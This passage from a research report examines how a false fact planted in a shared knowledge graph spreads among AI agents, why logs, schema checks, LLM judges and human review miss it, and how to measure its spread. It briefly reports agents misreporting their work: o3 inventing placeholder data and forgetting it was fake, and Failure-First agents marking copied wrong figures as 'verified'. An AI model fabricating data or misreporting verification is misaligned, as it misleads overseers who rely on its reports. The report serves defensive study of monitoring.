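Agents usually summarize what they have read before passing it on, and a summary is more likely to keep "Boreal owns Acme" than the reasons to doubt it. The two commercial memory products that Kwon tested turned every tentative remark into a confident one. Tekofsky reports a naturally occurring example from the AI Village, where o3 often made up plausible placeholder data when it could not find real data, and later forgot that the data was fake.

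The loss also accumulates. If each rewriting keeps a qualification 70% of the time, only 34% of qualifications survive three rewritings (0.7³). Later agents cannot restore a qualification they never saw, and they may find the more confident statement more persuasive. *Herd Behavior (2025)* reports that an agent's tendency to conform depends on the gap between its own confidence and that it perceives in its peers.

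However, summaries do not always strengthen a false belief. Xu and colleagues condensed the scripted conversations into a short record of beliefs, gave the record to the same model and asked the question again. The table covers six of the 13 models and shows how many of their originally correct answers became wrong in conversations without assigned roles.

| Model | Directly after the conversation | With only the summary |
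|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% |

The summary had less influence than the full conversation on 12 of the 13 models. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, became much worse. A summary may generally have less influence because it removes the pressure of several voices along with the detail. The models had also known the correct answers beforehand and could return to them, unlike the bank's agents.

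The study's results for summaries of role-played conversations are less reliable because two of its tables conflict. One reports that only 1.67% of GPT-5's correct answers changed. The other reports that GPT-5's error rate in the same condition rose to 39.33%, from 17.63% when it answered alone, which would require at least 26% of its correct answers to have changed.

### When groups correct errors

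Discussion can also help the truth spread. In *Physics of Agents*, Zou (2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. Communication improved their accuracy on mathematics questions, and agents with the correct answer had the strongest influence. Longer chains of agents can sometimes reduce error. Becker and colleagues tested groups of three agents on commonsense questions and found that correctly informing one agent gave the group 48% to 81% of the benefit of informing all three, while misinforming one did only 25% to 28% of the damage of misinforming all three.

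In these tests, an agent could often recognize a correct answer once another agent proposed it, for example by redoing the calculation. But reasoning alone can't establish who owns Acme, so for a fact like that the group needs evidence from outside the conversation.

Groups of identical or closely related models seem poor at catching their own errors. Bertalanič and Fortuna, in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that debate among copies of a model amplified errors and often did worse on hard benchmarks than a single copy alone. Shehata and Li (2026) recorded 12,804 attempts at tasks from three benchmarks. In teams dominated by related models, adding agents to check the logic made wrong answers more stable without making right ones more likely. This is a pattern in one set of experiments, though Shehata and Li call it a law.

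The benefit of using different models is less clear. Yu and colleagues compared groups that ran entirely on one model with groups in which the small model Qwen3-8B played the fabricator. They measured the percentage of false claims that the other agents accepted.

| Model judging the claims | Alone | Fabricator is the same model | Fabricator is Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 10.0 |
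| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2 | 34.0 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 52.3 | 30.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2 | 87.7 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0 | 68.3 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 96.0 | 93.6 |

The Claude models and GPT-5.5 resisted false facts from the small model much better than those from their own model, perhaps because the small model wrote less convincing articles. Llama 3.3 did slightly worse against the small model than against itself. The mixed groups judged a sample of only 100 claims, and the five judging agents in each group still shared one model. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how the model writing a false fact affects the result than of whether a team of different models would catch it.

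Instructions and training can make agents more independent, at some risk. When all three agents in Becker and colleagues' experiment were misinformed, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy under voting by up to 18 points. The warning caused no significant loss when the information was true. In the Oracle Poisoning study, where agents had no knowledge of their own to rely on, a general warning had no measurable effect. After Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist false consensus, it gave up 38.5% of its originally correct answers even when the other agents supported them. Adding examples of helpful advice to the training cut that share to 1.1%.

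An extra reviewer is not enough if it has no new information. Becker and colleagues added an agent that, just before the vote, listed unsupported claims. It changed 2% to 25% of the groups' final answers but never raised accuracy.

Specific contrary evidence worked better in the tests by Yu and colleagues, which again used Qwen3-8B. Once a claim had spread and the fabricator had left, articles refuting it reduced acceptance from 84.4% to 57.1%, and a correction sent directly to every remaining agent reduced acceptance to 27.8%. Marking all the genuine background pages as official from the start left acceptance at 83.4%. Those pages did not mention the invented person or product, so they gave the agents no reason to reject the claim.

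## Why monitoring misses the error

A bank that ran four agents on a shared graph would probably log what they did, validate what they wrote, and perhaps ask another model or an employee to review the results. All of these steps can miss the false triple (Boreal, owns, Acme) unless at least one compares it with the news item or another source that does not depend on the triple.

| Monitor | What it checks | Result in the Boreal example |
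|---|---|---|
| Run log | Whether each call finished, and how long it took | Every call succeeds |
| Schema validation | Whether the triple has a permitted form | One company may own another |
| Consistency check | Whether other triples contradict it | None does |
| Comparison with the graph | Whether the report matches the stored facts | It matches |
| Model acting as judge | Whether the evidence it receives supports the report | Passes if the evidence is the graph |
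| Human review | The same, plus whatever the reviewer knows or looks up | Passes if the reviewer sees only the report and the graph |

Many of these checks also come late. In *Building Trustworthy Graph-Agentic RAG for Social Good*, Bommireddy and Bommireddy (2026) trace a defect through five stages: the source and the graph, retrieval, reasoning, agents' handoffs and actions, and the people who use the result. The Boreal error starts in the first stage, but the reviewing agent doesn't look for errors until the fourth. By then one bad edge may have influenced many paths, and summaries and handoffs may have dropped the information needed to trace it. The defect may also look like a different problem, so an employee who learns that Boreal is under its limit might blame the risk agent's arithmetic. Their account synthesizes other research, and they did not test it on a working system.

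### Run logs

*FailureAtlas* (2026) points out that general monitoring tools count a request as a success if it returns the standard "OK" code within the allowed time. Every query in the Boreal example would count as a success.

Platforms designed for language models, such as LangSmith, record much more. According to *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), they can store every prompt, response and tool call, but people still have to read the entries one by one to notice wrong content. The bank's log would hold the news item and the false triple close together, because the extracting agent read the item and wrote the triple. The risk agent's part of the log would contain the triple but not the news item.

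*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tested logging and verification separately. When the experimenters planted well-formed but wrong tool results, systems without a verifier failed without warning 13.2% to 17.6% of the time. Adding a verifier reduced this to zero for the kinds of fault tested. Switching off the logs did not change how many tasks the system completed, but it removed the records people would use to diagnose a failure.

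*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs, mainly on Qwen3 models. The assistant had 4,286 software tests and 827 rule checks, yet the failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the output noticed about 70% of them. In one failure, a logging fault saved an error page where the system expected news, and a model turned it into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened. The errors arose during normal use, in text rather than in a knowledge graph.

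Wu included only failures during which every automated indicator showed no problem, so we can't use the study to estimate how many failures such indicators normally catch. In a review of 15 incidents, Wu found that the existing rules had prevented none of them, but that the rules, once extended, would stop 87% from happening again. The checks could also fail silently, and 67 of them had been running as empty commands for months.

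### Schema and consistency checks

The Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL) lets developers write rules that a graph must satisfy. *From Metadata to Meaning* (2026) gives the example of requiring every publication to have a DOI (a permanent identifier), a citation and named authors. The bank could similarly require every "owns" edge to join two companies and to carry a date and a source. The false triple would satisfy these rules if it linked to the news item, because the rules don't check whether the source supports the edge.

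A property that is not in the schema goes unchecked, according to *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026). If the bank's schema has no field for the status of a purchase, no validator can detect that this purchase was still under negotiation.

Validation can also make a graph look more reliable than it is. In *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026), a SHACL check lists the violations in a graph, a language model repairs them, and the cycle repeats until none remain. The entry for AlchemBERT, a materials science model, lacked its training dataset. The repair model added one based on the original sources, and the entry passed. It would presumably have passed with the wrong dataset too, as long as the triple had the right form. The system does store a source with every triple so that people can check a sample.

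Most validators return only a pass or a list of failures. Fierro (2026), in *Evidence-Carrying Validation for Knowledge Graphs*, built one that also returns the triples behind each result. It uses roughly 1.5 to 2.1 times the computing resources of ordinary validation. With this tool, an employee could see that a check on Boreal's total loans relied on the ownership triple, but would still have to compare that triple with the news item.

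*Less but Sufficient* (2026) reports that a consistency check can use paths in the graph to judge a fact only if a second path joins the same two entities, and that few of the facts in its tests had one. Boreal and Acme probably have no informative second path at first, but they get one if the risk agent writes back a combined loan total and links it to both companies. That path agrees with the ownership triple only because the agent derived the total from that triple.

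### Checking an answer against the graph

The reviewing agent in the Boreal example compares the report with the graph, which is a useful check on the writing agent. If the report had put Acme's loans at 35 million, the reviewing agent would have found 25 million in the graph. *VERITYGATE* (2026) automates this kind of check by testing whether the evidence, entities and numbers in a model's text appear in approved lists drawn from the graph. Across the settings tested, a batch of 150 texts contained at most 388 unapproved numbers, and at most 97 after the models had one chance to correct their work.

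But these checks cannot find an error in the graph itself. Both company names, the ownership triple and the 65 million total are all in the graph. *VeriCypher* (2025) describes a system that retrieves answers from a graph database and uses the same database to check that the names and relations in a query exist. Bommireddy and Bommireddy note that a verifier given only the retrieved part of a graph may have no access to a qualification in the original source.

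An answer can also follow from the graph and still be wrong because it leaves out part of the question. *Less but Sufficient* tested answers that a system could derive from a graph, using two standard sets of questions. When the question involved no date, number or ordering, 84% of these answers were exactly right on one set and 61% on the other. When the question did involve one of these, as the bank's question about a lending limit does, the figures were 22% and 3%.

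Checking answers against a separate reference avoids the circularity. *KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) turns a model's answer into a small graph and compares it with a source document or with Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. When the system checked two sets of news summaries against the original articles, its balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on faithful and on hallucinated text) was 76% and 71%. The comparison with Wikidata produced more false alarms than competing methods, which Haskins and Adams attribute to missing entries for obscure subjects.

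Using the bank's own graph as the reference could be worse than having no check. Suppose an agent consulted the company register and correctly reported that Boreal was only in talks with Acme. KEA Explain treats two triples as contradictory if two of their parts match and the third differs. It would therefore probably flag the correct statement as a hallucination and offer the graph's "owns" as the correction.

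An AI safety project called Failure-First found circular checking in its own work. Its agents shared status documents, one of which listed 17,311 test results as graded by a language model and 220 as ungraded. The project's operator queried the database and found that the actual numbers were 10,944 and 6,342. Over several sessions, agents had copied the wrong figures and updated the "last verified" date. At least once, an agent had "verified" a figure by comparing two documents, one of which an earlier agent had filled in from the other.

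This error arose naturally, in text documents. The project could not identify where the wrong figure came from, but it is close to the total number of results, 17,286, so an agent may once have counted all of them as graded. A single case cannot show how often agents do this, but this one shows that a "verified" label is of little use unless it records what someone compared the figure with.

### Language models as judges

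Unlike schema rules, a language model acting as judge can compare meanings. It could distinguish being in talks to buy a company from owning it if it were given the news item, but if it is given only the report, it has to judge whether the content seems plausible. Judges also tend to be too lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested 14 models as judges and found that their failure to reject bad outputs limited the accuracy of even a group of them.

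In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how detection changes as an error moves along a chain. Their four agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and passed text to one another instead of sharing a graph. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report, and the fourth reviewed it without access to the filings. Immediately after the first agent's step, Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers across 140 questions, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

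Two detectors then examined each agent's output. One, GPT-4o, looked for suspicious claims without knowing the correct figures. The other, a program, compared the numbers with the correct ones, which a monitor would not normally have.

| Output examined | GPT-4o judge | Comparison program | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
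| Written report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Nearly all of the decline happened before the review. An auditor can look up a cost figure in a filing, but checking a growth rate means redoing the calculation, and a sentence about "cost pressures" may contain no number. Similarly, at the bank, the statement "Boreal exceeds its limit" does not mention Acme.

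At the end, 82 errors (23.7%) escaped both detectors, but it is unclear how many of these would have misled a reader. The percentages are shares of all 346 planted errors, so an error that the writing agent left out seems to count as missed. In a later experiment on a different model, only 60.7% of the planted errors were still in the final report, even without any checks. Singh and Pawar also state that every error was detectable at the first stage, but the figure in their table is 97.7%.

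The second experiment tested other judges on the extracted figures, where errors are easiest to find. Detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. The judges found 71% to 98% of the wrong percentages but only 49% to 86% of the wrong dollar amounts, which more often looked plausible. Singh and Pawar conclude that without the source, even better models can detect only a limited share of errors. No judge could detect a perfectly plausible error without the source, but the large gap between models suggests that the limit is well above GPT-4o's 72%.

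Singh and Pawar estimate that the Qwen model's detection would fall to between 60% and 65% by the last stage, but they did not test this. They also do not report how often the judges flagged correct figures, which matters because a judge that flagged everything would score 100%.

### Checks at the end and at every handoff

The third experiment compared a chain with no checks, one with a final check, and one with a check at each of the three handoffs. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and every check used the same kind of program to compare numbers with reference values.

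| Result | No checks | Final check | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The experiment's design creates part of the gap between 58.4% and 16.2%. The final check could detect errors but not correct them, because no agent came after it to receive a correction. However many errors it found, the share of errors in the report was bound to stay close to the result with no checks. The two arrangements therefore differed in their ability to correct errors as well as in placement, although Singh and Pawar describe placement as the only difference. A bank could have its final check block the report or send it back to the writing agent, but the experiment tested neither option.

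The check at the first handoff flagged 75.4% of the planted errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. Singh and Pawar infer that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery by the third handoff, and they base a formula for survival on these rates. But the rates are again shares of all 346 errors, and earlier checks had removed most of those before the third. Only 24.6% remained in the writing agent's output, so the third check may have caught about 43% of the remaining errors (10.7 / 24.6). The same calculation gives 78% for the first check. Checking early still worked better, but the difference is smaller than in the original rates.

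In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the next agent omitted the wrong number but didn't insert the right one, leaving a gap in the report. This probably explains the lower quality score, which measured internal consistency rather than accuracy. A consistent report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

### Panels of judges

If one judge is unreliable, a bank might have several vote. Voting helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The task is much like deciding whether "Boreal is in talks to buy Acme" supports "Boreal owns Acme".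 The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct.

Kohli estimates the number of effectively independent votes as

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

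The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli calculates that a panel with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time; with independent errors, that figure would have been 0.02%.

Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped.

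The test probably exaggerates the problem for clear-cut facts. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable alternative readings. But the effective number of votes was still only 2.67 on the items where at least 80% of people agreed. And panel members who saw only the graph would share the same false triple, however differently they reasoned about Boreal.

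### Conflicts between documents

A monitor could catch the error by detecting that two sources disagree. Suppose one agent reads the Boreal news item and another reads a company register that still lists Acme's old owner. Neither document looks wrong by itself, so the monitor would have to see both.

Dividing the reading among agents can make this less likely. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 conflicts between numbers in the documents for 11 legal review tasks. They ran each task twice with each of three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) in each of three arrangements. In the first, a single agent did everything. In the second, a lead agent could read documents itself or delegate to workers. In the third, the lead could not read any documents and had to delegate to workers, each of which received a separate set. The agents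 worked with text and messages, not a graph.

| Arrangement | Agents read both claims | Lead or single agent had both claims | Final report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Optional delegation | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Required delegation | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

Requiring delegation helped agents find both claims, but the lead ended up with both much less often. Workers passed both claims to the lead in only 35.2% of the cases where they had collectively read them. Zhang and colleagues explain that a worker that sees only one of two conflicting figures has no reason to think it important and may leave it out of a summary.

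It also mattered whether one worker had read both claims. When one had, the final report flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, compared with 22.5% for a single agent on the same cases. When different workers had read them, the report flagged 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for the single agent. Even when both claims reached the lead, it flagged only 6 of 35 conflicts if the claims came from different workers, but 52 of 72 if one worker supplied both. These groups depended on what the agents happened to read and report, so their conflicts may have differed in other ways.

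The overall fall in detection from 16.2% to 13.2% is small, and the models differed: detection fell by 5.5 points for each GPT model but rose by 2 points for Claude. Required delegation also changed several things at once, so the study cannot separate the effect of delegating from that of dividing the documents or barring the lead from reading them. Optional delegation gave the best results for all three models. It is perhaps more worrying that the single agent flagged so few conflicts, even though it had read both claims in half of the cases.

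A shared graph could help by keeping both claims in one place, but only if each agent records its own. The agent reading the register might not record that Acme has the same owner as last year, because that fact is unremarkable.

### Human review

People eventually found the errors in both Wu's assistant and the Failure-First documents. Wu's user noticed something wrong with the output, and Failure-First's operator went back to the database. The report on Boreal looks normal, so a reader probably wouldn't notice anything wrong with it. A credit officer who reads the report and then opens the graph will see the same information the reviewing agent saw.

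The officer may still know something the agents do not, such as that the purchase has not closed. Otherwise, to catch the error, the officer needs access to the news item and a reason to open it. Bommireddy and Bommireddy warn that human review means little if reviewers lack time, access to sources or the authority to disagree.

### What better monitors need

Some monitors look for agents that behave unusually. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) represents a discussion as a graph in which each node is one agent's reply in one round and each edge is a message. A neural network learns to compress and reconstruct this graph. Replies it reconstructs poorly count as anomalies, and the system removes the most anomalous agent before the next round.

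In tests with four GPT-3.5 agents, GUARDIAN's detection rate ranged from 66.9% to 94.7%, depending on the task and whether the errors arose naturally or researchers planted them. This rate gives extra weight to early detection, so it is not the share of errors found. Between 8.3% and 30.7% of the agents it flagged had done nothing wrong. A high detection rate also did not always lead to many more correct answers. On a fact-checking task, the detection rate for natural errors was 91.5%, but accuracy rose only from 30.6% in an ordinary debate to 34.5%.

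GUARDIAN needs several agents to answer the same question over several rounds, with enough correct answers for the wrong ones to stand out. The bank's agents each do a different job, and all of them accept the same triple. If one agent checked the register and objected, GUARDIAN might well treat its reply as the anomaly.

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* recommends scoring an agent's output against a reference text before storing it in memory. For important outputs, a second model should also compare the output with the original context. AWS warns against relying on the first model's own estimate of its uncertainty. If a check detects a hallucination, the system should flag everything the agent stored in the same session and alert the other agents.

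This could catch the Boreal error, because the extracting agent has access to the news item when it writes the triple. The system would have to keep the item, pass it to the check, and set the threshold high enough that "in talks to buy" does not count as support for "owns". The guidance includes no test results, so it is hard to know how often such a check would succeed. The choice of reference text is also critical when agents write their conclusions back to the graph. The risk agent's conclusion about Boreal would pass if the check compared it with the graph entries it was based on.

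## Measuring how far an error spreads

The bank could measure how much harm one false triple can do by planting one in a copy of its system and comparing the resulting reports with those from an identical copy without it. Many of the experiments described so far work roughly like this, but they count different things, so their figures are hard to compare.

### The paired-run experiment

The basic procedure has six steps:

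1. Copy the graph and the agents' settings, so that planted errors can't affect real decisions.
2. Choose a fact whose true version is known, such as (Boreal, in_talks_with, Acme), and write a plausible false version, such as (Boreal, owns, Acme).
3. Run the agents on the clean copy, then run them again with the false fact in place. Keep the models, instructions, documents and questions the same.
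4. Log every read and write, including which stored facts an agent had retrieved when it wrote a new one.
5. For each agent that read the false fact, record whether it adopted, changed, flagged or dropped it.
6. Repeat this with many false facts, and repeat the clean runs too.

An agent adopts the fact by stating it as true or relying on it. It changes the fact by writing, for example, that Boreal has a minority stake in Acme. It flags the fact by expressing doubt about it, and drops the fact by not using it.

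The clean runs need repeating because agents do not behave identically every time. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026) reports on 20 tasks run five times each without a planted error, using the setting that makes a model's output least random. Most pairs of runs followed the same steps, but the average difference was still about 5%. Someone who compared a single clean run with a single planted run could mistake this variation for an effect of the error.

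In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked at how many measurements such an experiment needs. They estimated how strongly each of six agents responded to planted errors, using samples of different sizes. With 100 measurements per agent, the estimates varied 19% to 24% as much as they did with five. This is close to the 22% that ordinary sampling theory predicts (√(5/100)), so there is nothing special about 100. Halving the remaining uncertainty would take about 400 measurements per agent.

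### Four measures and a worked example

The survival rate is the share of planted facts still present in the final output. The adoption rate per handoff is the share of the false facts an agent reads that it then adopts. Reach is the number of later facts, agents and answers that depend on a given false fact. Time to detection is the time from when a false fact enters the graph to when a person or a check flags it.

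Suppose the bank plants 100 false ownership triples, one per run, with these invented results:

| Stage | Number of runs | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| False triple planted | 100 | |
| Risk agent reads it | 80 | 80% |
| Risk agent adopts it | 60 | 75% |
| Final report contains it | 45 | 75% |

The risk agent saw only 80 of the 100 triples and adopted 60 of them, so its adoption rate is 60 / 80 = 75%, not 60%. Multiplying the three shares gives the survival rate of 45% (0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.45) only because each is a share of what remained after the previous stage.

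Now suppose the same false claims also appear in the reports from 5 of 100 clean runs, perhaps because the extracting agent sometimes misreads the news item on its own. Planting then accounts for 45 − 5 = 40 percentage points. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 29 to 51 points, so even 100 runs of each kind give only a rough estimate.

The reach of a false fact is how much would have been different without it. In the original Boreal example, the triple affected one stored conclusion (that Boreal exceeds its limit), three later agents and one report. Measuring reach from a log of reads would overstate it, because an agent might retrieve 50 triples and use only three. It is more accurate to compare against the clean run, where a stored conclusion depends on the triple if it changes or disappears when the triple is absent. Average reach can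 also mislead. If one false fact affects 300 answers and 99 others affect none, the average is three, even though no single fact affected three answers.

Any measure of time to detection has to count the errors that nobody detects. Suppose the bank plants ten errors and watches for 30 days. Four are detected, after 1, 2, 3 and 10 days, and the other six are still undetected at the end. The average for the detected errors is four days, but the median for all ten is more than 30 days. Studies of real incidents are prone to underestimating detection time because researchers can only study failures that someone noticed.

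### When one false fact produces others

With write-back, a false fact can lead agents to store new false facts, which can lead to more. Let R be the average number of new false facts that each one directly produces. The expected total, including the original, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

when R is below 1. At R = 0.8, the total is five. At 0.9 it is ten, so a small error in measuring R can make a large difference to the prediction. When R is above 1, the expected number grows with each generation until something stops it, such as a correction or a lack of further conclusions to draw.

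*A Stochastic ISCS Markov Model for Fake News Propagation* (2026) uses a similar calculation for the early spread of a rumour among people. If each spreader contacts N people and persuades each one with probability p, then R = N × p. For a knowledge graph, N could be the number of times agents read the false fact, and p the chance that each reading leads to a new false entry. Eight readings, each with a 10% chance, give R = 0.8.

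Most false facts would do much less harm than the average suggests. With these numbers, and if each reading is independent, 43% of false facts would produce no others. About 60%, including those 43%, would result in a total of one or two false facts, including the original. A few would produce dozens. Even when R is above 1, many false facts stop spreading by chance. With 15 readings instead of eight, R is 1.5, but 39% of false facts would still eventually stop producing new ones.

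Unlike a rumour, which people lose interest in, a triple stays in the graph until someone removes it, and N rises with every query. A false fact that produces 0.8 others in its first month could pass a total of 1 in its second. Any estimate of R should therefore state how long the experimenters tracked the fact.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, apply the idea to agents that send each other messages. In their model, an agent has not met the false claim, has received it, is repeating it, or has rejected it. For a network in which every agent has k neighbours and all agents are alike, they derive

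R = q × τ × k

where q is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after receiving it, and τ is the average exposure that each neighbour gets before the sender is corrected. Here R counts agents rather than facts. Like the risk criterion of Xie and colleagues, it depends on how the agents are connected.

Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents with q = 1/3 and τ = 0.12. Raising the number of neighbours from 16 to 30 increased R from 0.64 to 1.2. The share of simulations in which at least seven agents adopted the claim rose from 4.6% to 19.6%. Large outbreaks therefore became more likely as R passed 1, but there was no sudden jump, and most outbreaks stayed small even when R was above 1.

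They also show that adding neighbours does not raise R if each agent divides a fixed amount of communication among them. This exception probably doesn't help the bank, because a graph can return the whole triple to any number of agents, and a new reader does not weaken the triple's effect on the others.

In a test with six agents running on grok-4.3, the researchers planted a false claim with one agent and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it. The average was 0.67 for an agent with two neighbours, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. In every case, one third of the exposed agents adopted the claim on average, so the increase came entirely from exposing more agents.

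However, that one third was built into the experiment. Each agent saw a reliability score for the false message (0.80) and for its own evidence (0.74 to 0.90), and the model followed the higher score in all 420 decisions. Only two of the six possible scores for its own evidence were below 0.80. The test confirms the arithmetic of exposure, but it can't show how readily agents adopt ordinary hallucinations. It also shows why a first count above 1 does not guarantee growth. When all six agents were connected, all of them saw the claim in the first round, so it could not spread any further.

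The bank could estimate R from its lineage records by counting the false facts in each generation. If 100 planted facts directly produce 80 false ones and those produce 64, R is 0.8 both times. R may well change between generations, because agents may find the derived facts less often than the planted ones. A single burst can also distort R. In the earlier example with holding companies, one false ownership edge produced 44 others at once, but the rule could then derive nothing more.

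### Where a run departs from its clean twin

Researchers can use logs to find when a planted error first changes what the agents do. Mazhar and colleagues compared 614 pairs of clean and altered runs on 32 tasks that involved documents, tables, images or audio. The agents ran on GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen3-235B and shared a workspace, where each one stored its results for the others. The team planted errors mainly in the extracted content, for example by swapping table columns or corrupting numbers, and did not change the original files.

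They reduced each log to a list of steps, such as which agent acted, which tool it called and whether the call succeeded. They ignored the wording. The difference between two runs is

d = (steps to insert, delete or replace) / (steps in the longer run)

A value of 0 means the lists match, and 1 means they have nothing in common. The first divergence point is the first step at which the lists differ.

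| Steps compared with clean run | Answer compared with clean run | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 40.3% |
| Different | Different | 39.9% |
| Nearly the same | Different | 15.3% |
| Nearly the same | Same | 4.5% |

In the 15.3% of cases where only the answer changed, the agents followed their usual steps but worked from false information. In one case, a watermark on an image led to a shorter list of fractions, although the same agents used the same tools in the same order as in the clean run. These runs also used about as many tokens as the clean ones, so a monitor that looked for unusual activity or token use would probably have missed them.

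In the largest group, by contrast, the runs changed but their final answers did not. After the researchers put stray symbols in a spreadsheet's number cells, for example, one run grew from three steps to nine but gave the same answer as before. Mazhar and colleagues say such runs recovered the correct answer, but they define recovery as matching the clean run. The clean run may itself have been wrong, so the 40.3% is not a rate of correct answers.

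The Boreal error might change very little in the log. Suppose the clean run has nine steps and the false triple adds one, a query for Acme's loans. Then d = 1/10 = 0.1. That is only twice the average difference between repeated clean runs, so it could easily pass for ordinary variation. The first divergence point would be the extra query, which shows when the false triple first changed the run but not how it got into the graph.

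Yu, Lu and colleagues compare the content of each agent's input and output as well as the final answer, which helps distinguish an agent that received an error from one that made it worse. Their method, REPA, estimates how much of a change in an agent's input carries through to its output, then combines the estimates along the chain. In a simplified version, if the risk agent passes on 80% of a change and the writing agent passes on 90%, 72% reaches the report. The full version uses matrices because one kind of error can turn into another.

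REPA was tested on planted errors in text, using three Qwen models and six ways of organizing the agents. Its predictions ranked the conditions well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for the best simpler method. It was less good at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, against 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. The bank could therefore use it to decide which of two designs is riskier, but should be wary of using it to forecast a survival rate.

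In the same experiments, a factual error in the input that all agents shared reduced accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The same kind of error given to only one agent reduced it by about 2 to 4 points. A shared graph resembles the shared input, at least for facts that every agent retrieves.

### When the average error falls

Some researchers measure errors that arise naturally and track how the average changes from agent to agent. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten subjects including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers as text.

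The researchers split each answer into separate claims, gave every claim a hallucination score from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores for each answer. Each claim's score combined a comparison with reference facts and a model's judgement. If h₁ is the first agent's average and h_L the last agent's, the total change is h_L − h₁, and the relative change at the handoff to agent i is (h_i − h_(i−1)) / h_(i−1). They also used the amplification factor, h_L / h₁, which Jamshidi applied to group discussions.

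| Measure | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| First agent's hallucination score | 0.413 | 0.422 |
| Last agent's hallucination score | 0.345 | 0.272 |
| Amplification factor | 0.837 | 0.645 |
| First agent's factual accuracy | 0.795 | 0.789 |
| Last agent's factual accuracy | 0.790 | 0.769 |

Longer chains had lower hallucination scores but also slightly lower factual accuracy. Jamshidi and colleagues explain that later agents removed some correct details along with the errors.

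Part of the improvement may come from the order of the models. GPT-5.3's overall score is the same as the average for first agents, and Llama's is the same as the score for the third agent. This suggests that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek second and Llama third in the main experiment. The score might then have fallen at each step simply because the later models hallucinated less.

A separate comparison of three-agent chains varied the order of the models. The final score was 0.263 or 0.271 when Llama went last, 0.286 or 0.304 when DeepSeek did, and 0.326 or 0.338 when GPT-5.3 did. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first, so reading other agents' answers seems to have helped it. But with the same model in both positions, the score falls by only about 0.09 from first to last, compared with 0.15 in the main experiment.

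An average score also doesn't show what happened to a particular false claim. If the first agent writes ten claims, two of them false, and the next agent adds ten true ones, the share of false claims falls from 20% to 10%. Both false claims are still in the graph, though, so their survival rate is 100%.

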